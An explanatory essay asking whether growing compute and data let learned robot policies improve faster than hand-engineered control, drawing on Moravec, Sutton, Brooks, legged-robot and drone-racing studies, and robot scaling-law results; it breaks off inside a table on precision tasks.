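# Is computing power making robots improve faster than human engineers could make them?

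## What the claim says, and what is needed to test it

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which machines learn skills from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that people wrote. It now overlaps heavily with work on large neural networks, and some researchers call the combined field physical AI. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) defines the term in *Physical AI* as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and adds that the field has not yet agreed on a definition.

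Growing computing power and data, according to one forecast, let robots and the AI systems that design and train them improve faster than human-directed engineering could improve them. People have made versions of this forecast for decades. Human-directed engineering means development in which people choose the design, write the control rules and decide what to try next. The forecast combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and looking at a specific robot makes them easier to distinguish.

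### One robot, taught to walk twice

A four-legged robot might have three electric motors in each leg and sensors that measure its joint angles and the tilt and turning speed of its body. The program or neural network that turns those readings into the next motor command is the robot's policy, and the question is where the policy comes from.

An engineer can derive it from physics. Treat the body as one rigid block and the legs as weightless. If $f_i$ is the force of the ground on foot $i$, and $r_i$ is that foot's position relative to the centre of mass, then

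$$m\,a = \sum_i f_i + m\,g, \qquad I\,\dot{\omega} \approx \sum_i r_i \times f_i$$

where $m$ is the mass, $a$ the acceleration of the body, $g$ gravity, $I$ the body's resistance to turning and $\dot{\omega}$ its angular acceleration. Feet can push on the ground but not pull, and they slip if the sideways force gets too large relative to the downward one. The engineer fixes the order in which the feet lift. A computer then searches for forces that keep the body on its intended path for the next half second or so, converts them into motor commands, applies the first of these, and solves the whole problem again a moment later. This is model-predictive control, a common kind of hand-engineered control, meaning a policy that people write from models of the robot's physics. It tends to fail where the model is wrong, for instance on loose gravel that the equations treat as solid floor.

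Reinforcement learning gets to a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. The policy is now a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$. The engineer writes a reward $r_t$ for each moment $t$, say points for matching the requested speed and deductions for wasted energy and for falling over. Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

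which is the expected total reward, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 so that early rewards count for more. At first the robot falls over immediately. The training algorithm makes actions that led to better-than-expected results more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A physical robot would break long before the end, so most of the falling happens in simulation, a program that computes the physics of many virtual copies in parallel. The price is the reality gap, the loss of performance when a policy that works in simulation moves to the physical machine.

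Imitation learning uses human demonstrations instead of the search. A person steers the robot while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and training fits the network to copy those demonstrations. Engineers extend this approach with a robot foundation model, a large network that they pretrain on broad data, typically from many tasks and often from many robots, and then adapt to particular jobs. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person writing each one) might take over some of the engineer's work. It could write the reward, start the training run, find in the logs that the robot drags one leg, and revise. This still requires a verifier, an automatic or human test of whether an attempt succeeded.

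Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In a made-up but plausible example, a network with 200,000 adjustable numbers needs about 400,000 FLOP per decision. At fifty decisions a second, it uses 20 million FLOP per second, which is very little for a modern chip. Training takes roughly six FLOP per adjustable number per simulated step, so two billion steps take $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, not counting the simulator. The trained network would need nearly four years of continuous walking to use that much, so almost all of the computing happens before the robot takes a real step.

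### Three comparisons

The most familiar version of the claim is that learned policies improve faster than hand-engineered ones on the same kind of task. Another version compares an AI system doing the engineer's job with a human team given the same assignment. One version can easily be true when the other is false. For example, a coding agent might be very good at writing model-predictive controllers, which are usually engineered by hand. The agent could then outperform the human team even if those controllers improved faster than learned policies.

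The strongest version of the claim is that there is a feedback loop, in which an improved AI system speeds up the next improvement. Better tools have always sped up engineering, but usually by a fixed amount. Suppose one improvement adds 10% to a system's ability, and each later round adds $k$ times as much as the round before. If $k = 0.5$, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, and the total never passes 20 points. If $k$ is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink. Both cases are feedback loops, but only the second supports claims of runaway progress.

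Each comparison also implies a causal claim. If learned policies do improve faster, computing power might be the reason, but so might better motors, cheaper cameras, or more people working on learning than on control. Faster chips also help hand-engineered controllers, which can then look further ahead in the same fraction of a second. Showing that compute and data cause the improvement requires varying them while holding the other factors fixed. Researchers attempt roughly this when they fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its data, size or training compute.

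"Faster" also describes the rate of improvement, not the level of performance. In one year, a learned policy might go from completing 10% of its attempts to 40%, while a hand-engineered rival goes from 95% to 97%. The learned policy gained 30 percentage points and its rival gained two, but the learned policy is still too unreliable for a factory to use. The hand-engineered policy also eliminated 40% of its failures and the learned one only a third, so by that measure the hand-engineered policy improved faster. A claim about which is improving faster therefore means little unless it specifies the scale. A claim that one will overtake the other also needs a reason to think that the trends will last.

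### Where the idea comes from

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

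The argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it doesn't settle what happens with a coding agent that is skilled at reward functions but bad at choosing gearboxes. Good did expect an intermediate period when people and machines would produce the best intellectual work by collaborating closely, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He also thought people would arrive at the design of the first such machine by successive approximation, through speculation, theory and experiment. He didn't estimate how long a round of experiment takes, which matters a lot for robots because some rounds involve physical hardware.

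Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied both the argument from hardware and the best-known reason to doubt that robots will keep up with the rest of AI. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that robots struggle with what people find easy is now called Moravec's paradox. In *Rise of the Robots*, he attributed it to evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain for recognising things and getting around, but arithmetic had no survival value, so people do it badly and with great effort. If that is right, human intuition is a poor guide to which robot tasks are close to solved, and fast progress in mathematics or programming needn't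 carry over to robots' hands and legs.

Moravec nonetheless thought the hard skills would come with enough computing. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he ranked vision programs by the computer speed they needed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter took 10,000. He estimated the brain's speed from the retina, which makes about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. He compared rising performance to a flood that would cover arithmetic first, then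 chess, with locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last skills it reached.

In the same paper, Moravec compared learning with writing programs by hand. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, finely hand-crafted programs gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many parameters that learning set them better than overworked programmers could. He cited character recognition, which moved from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to programs that learned whole character sets from examples. On this account, learning becomes the better method for a task only once enough computing power is available.

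Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Graphics processors of the 2020s perform more than $10^{14}$ low-precision operations per second, though that unit isn't quite the same as his. His robot forecast was less accurate. He expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By then shops sold small robot vacuum cleaners, but no robots that could do that range of chores.

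In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already pointed out a weakness in Moravec's argument. Moravec's examples (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because progress there seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to solve those problems. Moravec agreed in reply that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but held that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

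He also sketched a model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when workstations become fast enough. Ten researchers with supercomputers have the necessary speed by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given amount of computing and a given number of researchers produce. Such a formula is still missing. The present debate is close to the 1998 exchange, with coding agents in place of some of the researchers and robot data in place of "knowledge".

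In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) turned the crossover into a general rule, based on his reading of seventy years of AI history. He argues that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps in the short run, but in the long run progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. A breakthrough then comes from search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computing, and his examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

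None of these examples is a robot. In chess and Go, a program can play millions of games against itself using only computing power, and the rules determine exactly who won. A walking robot has neither advantage outside a simulator, so how far the pattern extends to robots depends on whether simulation or data collection can make up for the lack.

Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied that human design was still there but in different places. In image recognition, people had designed the front end of convolutional networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also design the network for each problem, choose the training regime and label the examples, and labelling puts human knowledge into a system just as writing a rule does. Brooks called ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He proposed counting everything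 a solution requires, including human ingenuity, data, money and energy. Energy matters for a machine that has to carry its own computer. By his figures, a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give the human contribution. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he counts that as very little built-in knowledge, while Brooks considers it central to the method. Brooks is right that somebody still wrote the four-legged robot's reward, built its simulator and chose its network. Progress could still be faster, because the work of building a simulator might help with a hundred tasks, rather than the single task a controller handles. His objection therefore applies mostly to the claim that compute alone is responsible. It is also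 much of the reason the comparison of developers matters, because a coding agent might do the work that people now put into rewards, simulators and networks.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest way to compare learned policies with hand-engineered ones is to test both on the same robot and task, record the human hours spent on each, and repeat the comparison over several years. The results would support the claim if the learned policies gained more per year on a scale fixed in advance, if those gains grew when only compute or data increased, and if they transferred to objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The results would count against the claim if the learned policies' advantage disappeared once the hours spent on rewards, simulators and demonstrations were counted, or if their performance levelled off while compute kept rising.

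Moravec named a stricter test for his own view. He said the assumption that computing is enough would be wrong if computers matched the whole brain in power and robots still lacked particular human or animal skills. He also reported that buyers in the 1990s wanted robots to work for about six months without a serious problem, and that they sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Short demonstrations can't show whether a policy meets that standard.

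A test of agents against engineers needs to give both the same task, deadline and budget, and to verify the results on the physical robot, not only in the simulator the agent has been tuning against. A win for the agent means less if people picked the problem, built the test and threw out the bad runs. A win on tasks that a computer can score in seconds is also weak evidence about tasks where each trial takes an afternoon and requires a technician.

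The feedback loop is the hardest to establish, because one impressive result isn't enough to show it. Suppose a new version of the walking robot takes ten weeks, four for software and six for building and testing hardware. An agent that did the software instantly would cut this to six weeks, but a far better software-only agent the year after would save no more time. Evidence for a loop would be a second and third round in which the improved system again shortened the round that followed. In this example, those further savings would have to come from the six weeks of hardware work.

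## How simulation turns computing power into robot skill

Robots that learn to walk by trial and error fall a lot. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a way to train humanoid robots under conditions close to those of a single physical machine, with only 83 minutes of experience per run. The method cuts the average number of falls from over 2,000 to 440, which is still about one every eleven seconds. In a simulator, a fall does no damage and a faster computer provides more practice per hour, so simulation is the most direct way to turn computing power into robot skill.

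### Four thousand robots on one chip

Much of the early work used ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with four legs. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 copies of it at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Older set-ups usually computed the physics on the main processor and sent the results to the GPU, where the neural network ran. Moving the data could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own calculations. Rudin and colleagues kept the physics, the policy and the reward on the GPU, so very little data had to move. According to *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), simulating many robots in parallel entirely on the GPU now lets people train complex policies in minutes on consumer hardware.

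Fifty times per simulated second, each robot's sensor readings go into the policy: its speed and tilt, its joint angles, its previous action, and the height of the ground at 108 points around it. The policy returns a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and a simple controller turns these targets into motor torques. The simulator then works out how the body moves and computes a reward from nine terms that people wrote. The main term is

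$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^* - v\rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the horizontal velocity that the robot should have and $v$ the velocity it actually has, in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.37. Other terms subtract points for bouncing, jerky commands, high torques and collisions.

After 24 of these steps, about half a second of movement, the training algorithm updates the policy. It uses a second network, the critic, which estimates $V(s)$, the total reward to expect from situation $s$ onwards. In its simplest form, the training signal for an action is

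$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$A_t$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. The update makes actions with a positive $A_t$ more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative $A_t$ less likely. Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, because half a second of movement is too little evidence for a big change. The robots then continue with the new policy, and any that have fallen start again.

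A policy that can't yet keep a robot standing learns nothing useful from a staircase, so the difficulty adjusts to each robot. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch of terrain starts next time on a harder patch, and a robot that covers less than half the required distance goes back to an easier one. The steps get higher as the difficulty increases, from 5 to 20 cm. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs. After 1,000 updates, robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain.

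The amount of practice is easy to work out. With $N$ robots taking $n$ steps per update, over $K$ updates at $f$ steps per second, the total is

$$T = \frac{N\,n\,K}{f} = \frac{4096 \times 24 \times 1500}{50} \approx 2.9 \text{ million seconds} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

Each of the 4,096 simulated robots walked for only twelve minutes in total, but the policy learned from all of them. Training took under 20 minutes, so together the robots gathered experience at least 2,400 times faster than real time. At that rate, a year of practice takes about three and a half hours of computing.

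Adding robots eventually stops helping. In these experiments, training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, after which the gains slowed. If the amount of data per update stays fixed, adding robots shortens the stretch of movement each one contributes. Performance dropped sharply once the stretches were too short for the algorithm to connect an action with its consequences.

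### The reality gap

A policy trained this way fits the simulator, and the simulator is always partly wrong. Real motors respond late, cables add weight, and some floors are more slippery than others. These errors cause the reality gap, and the usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. If $\xi$ stands for the friction, masses, delays and so on, training looks for

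$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and engineers choose the distribution $p$. A policy that depends on one exact friction value scores badly on average, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range. The hope is that the real robot lies somewhere inside that range. Rudin and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and shoved each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to a metre per second.

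A policy trained with randomization may walk more cautiously than one trained for a known floor, because it has to cope with every floor. Randomization also can't help much with kinds of error that nobody thought to vary. The alternative is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained on 30 simulated versions of ANYmal with masses varied by up to 15%, and they also measured its motors, which drive the joints through springs and are very hard to describe with equations. They used less than four minutes of movement on the real robot to train a small network to predict the torque at each joint, then put that network inside the simulator.

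The motor measurements were essential. Hwangbo and colleagues repeated the same training with idealised motors, and again with a physics-based motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. Randomising the masses didn't compensate for the inaccurate motor models, and more computing would presumably have fitted the policy even more closely to those inaccuracies.

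### Learned walking against hand-engineered walking

With the corrected simulator, a desktop computer simulated nine days of walking in four hours. Hwangbo and colleagues then compared their learned policy with the best hand-engineered controller available for ANYmal, which planned movements by solving an optimisation problem as the robot walked. They gave both the same 30-second series of random velocity commands. The learned policy's average velocity error was 0.143 m/s, and the hand-engineered controller's was 62% larger, at 0.231 m/s. (The paper's text gives the gap as 95%, which doesn't match its own averages.) The learned policy also used less power, 78 watts against 97. A separate policy raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s, and another got it back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, which no earlier controller had done on a comparably complex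 robot.

Designing and tuning the reward took about two days for walking and about a week for getting up. Hwangbo and colleagues say that hand-engineered controllers usually take months and that the work starts again for each new manoeuvre. They also expect development time to keep falling as computers get faster, because all the tuning of a learned policy happens in simulation. These are the developers' own estimates, not the result of a timed contest, and they leave out much earlier work, including a fast contact simulator built by some of the team and a robot and motor sensors that took years to develop. Brooks's accounting would include all of this work in the total.

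Rudin and colleagues' set-up ran about 45 times faster than this one, measured in simulated time per hour of computing, and appeared less than three years later. The gain came from both newer chips and software that people had rewritten to suit them. People still had work to do after training. Early policies dragged a leg or held the body at an odd height, and the team adjusted the reward until they stopped. On the real robot, the terrain map built from laser scans had errors that the simulated one lacked, so the team limited the speed to 0.6 m/s. The same set-up worked without changes for an ANYmal carrying an arm, but Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

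### Drone racing

The most careful comparison with model-predictive control comes from racing drones, which fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned policy against two hand-engineered methods. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, then uses model-predictive control to follow it. Contouring control starts with a rougher path and sets the drone's speed along it during the flight. All three methods used the same simplified model of the drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful attempts.

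| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The hand-engineered methods were faster when the physics matched their model, but lost when it changed. To find out why, Song and colleagues first trained a policy on the same objective as the model-predictive controller, staying close to the precomputed flight. The policy followed that flight less accurately than the controller did, and both did badly under realistic physics. They then rewarded the policy for progress towards the next gate instead, without any domain randomization, and it completed the course under realistic physics. Reinforcement learning won here because it could work directly on the real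 goal, not because it was the better optimiser. The hand-engineered methods need a simpler objective that a computer can optimise during flight.

This is good evidence for learning, but only weak evidence that computing power was the reason it succeeded. The learned policy that later raced human pilots trained in ten minutes on a standard workstation, while planning the fastest flight for trajectory tracking took hours. Careful engineering could also make the older methods reliable at lower speeds. With a cap on thrust, trajectory tracking achieved a 100% success rate at 6.12 seconds per lap. Someone who cares more about avoiding crashes than saving time might reasonably prefer that to 5.35 seconds and an 85% success rate.

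Song and colleagues' drone got its position from cameras around the hall, an advantage human pilots don't have. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, removed this advantage with Swift, a drone that uses only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. They trained its policy with 100 simulated drones for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, measured the errors in the simulator's physics and the drone's position estimates, added them to the simulator, and trained for another 20 million steps.

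Swift raced three human champions on a track that they had practised on for a week, and won 15 of 25 races. It set the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. In simulated tests, model-predictive control again had the fastest lap under ideal conditions but couldn't finish a lap under realistic physics or noisy sensing. A policy that relied on domain randomization failed in the same way, so the 50 seconds of real flight mattered a great deal. A second round of measuring and retraining brought almost no improvement.

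Only part of Swift was learned by trial and error. People built the system that locates the gates and combines that information with data from the motion sensors. They also modelled the battery and motor electronics, and wrote a reward for making progress while keeping the next gate in view. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed, whereas human pilots cope with both.

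According to *Race to Recovery* (2026), reinforcement learning has overtaken model-predictive control in racing and drifting generally. Its evidence includes Swift and a superhuman driver in the racing game Gran Turismo. In these cases, the vehicle is at the limit of its grip or thrust and small modelling errors cause crashes, so the advantage may be much smaller in ordinary driving or flying.

### Humanoids in minutes

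Humanoids have more joints than four-legged robots and fall more easily, so they need more practice. PPO is wasteful here because it throws away each batch of experience after one update. Off-policy algorithms store old experience and keep learning from it. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) used two such algorithms to train walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single consumer GPU. Training included rough ground, regular pushes, and random variation in friction, mass and the delay before an action takes effect. The team also ran policies on real robots, and a G1 completed a dance of more than two minutes, although that kind of motion took four larger GPUs to train. People still chose the reward, but it had fewer than ten terms, while earlier humanoid work often used more than twenty.

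Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, report a similar result on a real G1 after minutes of training, compared with hours for PPO. They used a network at least five times larger than is usual for such algorithms and updated it less often, only twice for every 1,024 new steps of experience.

The fastest result so far is from *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026). The XSoma program trained a simulated G1 to follow velocity commands over rough ground in 46 seconds on four H100 data-centre GPUs. It uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the robot's next state. The policy then practises inside the world model, which runs about 65 times faster than the simulator. Because the world model is a neural network, XSoma can also calculate directly how a small change to the policy would change the reward, instead of estimating this from random trials.

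XSoma trained 12.3 times faster than one of Seo and colleagues' algorithms, but it used four GPUs and theirs used one. On equal hardware, XSoma took 2.5 minutes and was 3.8 times faster. These times exclude 20 seconds to three minutes of start-up, and nobody has yet tried the policy on a real robot. The improvement is still large, and most of it came from better methods, since XSoma needed only an eighth as many simulated steps. Faster chips alone would have helped little. An earlier world-model program ran barely faster on an H100 than on a consumer card, because its training was a long chain of small calculations that had to be done one after another. Bohlinger and Peters shortened the chain and spread the work over several GPUs.

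All three humanoid papers compare learning algorithms with one another, not with hand-engineered controllers. They are evidence that learning to walk is getting much faster, but they don't show how learned walking on a humanoid compares with model-predictive control.

Shorter training matters mainly because engineers train repeatedly. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, test it on the robot, correct the simulator's errors and train again. Suppose the work other than training takes four hours per round. Cutting training from four hours to 15 minutes then nearly halves the round. Cutting it again to one minute saves only about 5%, because testing and correction already take up almost all of the round. Hwangbo and colleagues' prediction that faster computers will keep shortening development therefore holds only while computing takes up a large part of each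 round, or if the other work also gets faster.

### Why handling objects is harder

Kim and colleagues observe that simulated training has so far transferred best in fairly constrained settings, such as four-legged walking and grasping with simple grippers. Flying and walking are easier to simulate because there is little contact to model. A drone in the air touches nothing, and a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet. The machine also stays the same, so a few minutes of measurement can permanently correct the simulator. A robot that handles household objects keeps encountering new shapes, weights and surfaces, and measuring one mug doesn't help much with simulating another.

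Simulating contact takes a lot of computation, even for walking. Rudin and colleagues checked only the robot's feet, lower legs, knees and body for collisions, and their simulator still ran half as fast in the first minutes of training, when the robots were crowded together and falling over. A hand turning an object makes many contacts that last only a fraction of a second. Soft materials are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a simulator needs hundreds or thousands of points to represent how a towel stretches, folds and touches itself.

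Friction also matters in a different way. Suppose two fingers hold a mug of mass $m$ by pressing on opposite sides with force $N$ each. Friction can support the mug only if

$$2\mu N \ge m g$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A 0.4 kg mug needs 2.5 newtons from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.8, and 4.9 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.4. Domain randomization would teach the policy to squeeze hard enough for the slippery case, which is fine for a mug. The same grip might crush a paper cup. Randomization works well for walking because one careful gait suits many floors, but with objects the right action often depends on the property that varies, and the robot has to find it out by looking or touching.

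Robot hands can still be trained in simulation. OpenAI trained one this way to solve a Rubik's cube, but according to Rudin and colleagues the training took several months. Robots can also learn without a simulator. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI*, describes SERL, a system that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects directly on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. SERL reuses old experience, as the humanoid methods do, and depends on equipment that scores each attempt and resets the scene automatically. A faster computer doesn't speed up physical practice. One robot arm gains an hour of experience per hour, so collecting experience faster requires more arms.

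## How much more data and compute improve robot manipulation

Physical practice is slow, so teams that want robots to handle many kinds of objects usually rely on imitation learning and expect performance to improve with more demonstrations. Several groups have measured how quickly it improves.

### From web images to robot actions

The usual starting point is a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. It can recognise a shoe and understand an instruction to put it on the rack, but it has no way to move an arm. Engineers therefore attach a second, smaller network that produces movements, and train the combination on demonstrations. If $o_t$ is what the cameras show at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the demonstrator's next $H$ actions, training looks for

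$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big]$$

which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible in the situations where people took them.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the stages for a model from the electronics company Xiaomi. Its smaller network produces actions by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated sequence of actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, and teaches the network the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the network turns pure noise into a sequence of movements in five steps. This is better than predicting an average action, because demonstrators often do the same task differently. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the cup.

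For pretraining, Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data from people doing tasks with handheld grippers, without any robot. Labelling this much data by hand would have been too slow, so a separate vision-language model described how the scene changed in each short clip. It labelled the whole collection in about two weeks. The next stage used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to adapt the pretrained model to robot arms and to the kinds of commands people give.

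The last stage of training tunes the model for specific tasks. After tuning on 36 hours of demonstrations for four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts. An earlier robot foundation model, π0.5, succeeded in 40% after tuning on the same tasks. Each model had only ten attempts per task.

Astribot, a robot maker, orders the training stages differently for its model Lumo-1. According to *Mind to Hand* (2025), the team first further trained a vision-language model on pictures and text about planning and spatial relations, before showing it any robot actions. They then trained it on recordings from several kinds of robot, followed by recordings from Astribot's own two-armed robot with written reasoning about each action. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the actions match the reasoning. The team also grouped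 small arm movements into a fixed library, with 150 entries for the left arm, so that the model could predict the next movement much as it predicts the next word.

Much of the data in these early stages comes from sources other than the robot that will do the job. *Physical AI* reports that 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase of π0.5 came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, yet the model could control such robots in homes it had never encountered. It also describes blind trials in which the Toyota Research Institute compared pretrained models with models trained on a single task. The pretrained models needed only a fifth to a third as much task data to perform equally well, but their results were mixed without task-specific tuning. Pretraining seems to reduce the data needed to teach a robot a new skill, but it does not reliably remove the need for task-specific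 training.

### The power law

Scaling studies usually fit a curve of the form

$$\text{error} = F + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, in hours or demonstrations. $F$ is the floor, the error that would remain however much data of this kind the team collected. $A$ sets the size of the reducible error, the part above the floor, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that part shrinks. To halve the reducible error, the data has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$.

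Suppose a robot trained on 1,000 hours of demonstrations fails in 60% of its attempts, and the floor is 10%. The reducible error is 50 percentage points, and halving it would lower the failure rate to 35%. This takes a total of 4,000 hours of demonstrations if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 32,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.2. Halving the reducible error again, which would lower the failure rate to 22.5%, takes 16,000 hours in the first case and just over a million in the second.

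Sartor and Thompson (2024) made the first broad attempt to measure these exponents for robots in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute, and fitted a separate curve to each experiment, using the failure rate as the error. The last column of the table shows how much data, model size or compute must increase to halve the reducible error at the median exponent.

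| Resource | Curves fitted | Median $\alpha$ | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Compute | 24 | 0.105 | 736 times |

More data also helps more on tasks like those in the training data. The mean exponent for those tasks was 0.389, so halving the reducible error would take six times the data. For unfamiliar tasks it was 0.155, so the same reduction would take nearly 90 times the data.

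These numbers are rough. Many experiments had only three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three points almost regardless of what caused them. The averages also leave out the 13% of experiments with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot worse. All 24 compute curves came from one paper, whose experiments varied how many times the model went through its training data, so they give little evidence about what happens when compute and data grow together.

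Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. The scaling exponents for robots are larger, but they describe failure rates, while those for language models describe errors in predicting text, and one can't be converted directly into the other. The average best success rate across the robot experiments was only 67%. Each halving of the failure rate multiplies the data needed by the same factor, so the last few percentage points require by far the most data.

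### Larger datasets

In 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported pretraining on a much larger dataset, with over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. *Physical AI* summarises the company's claim that error fell as a power law in the amount of data, while small models eventually stopped improving. The evidence comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed, and it concerns errors in predicting actions rather than success at completing tasks.

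Xiaomi used physical robots to test the effect of more pretraining data. The team pretrained the same model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of data, a fifth of its full collection, because it didn't have enough compute to use more. It then trained each version further in the same way and tested it on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The tasks were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were new.

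The robot succeeded in 26% of attempts without this pretraining, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. On the shoe task, success rose from zero to 75%. This is some of the best evidence that more data makes robots better, because the team changed only the amount of pretraining data.

The last three failure rates, 47%, 31% and 25%, lie close to a power law with $\alpha$ at roughly 0.3 and no floor. On that curve, the full 100,000 hours would cut failures to around 15%, and cutting them to 1% would take hundreds of millions of hours. Three points are too few to forecast that far out, and task-specific tuning or a better algorithm could change the curve. But adding more of the same data looks like a very slow way to get from a robot that usually works to one that almost always does.

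The variety of training data probably matters more than its volume. *Physical AI* describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who taught robots single tasks from demonstrations with handheld grippers. Performance in new places roughly followed a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same environments eventually stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments. The number of hours in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its value, and comparing Generalist AI's 270,000 hours with Xiaomi's 100,000 doesn't mean much without knowing what those hours contain.

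### The cost of precision

Putting shoes on a rack leaves a lot of room for error, unlike much factory work. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more data a robot needs as the tolerance shrinks. They trained over 100 policies in simulation with the same learning algorithm. In one task, a robot arm had to push a square peg into a hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent differed greatly from one clearance to another.

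| Clearance | $\alpha$ | Extra demonstrations needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
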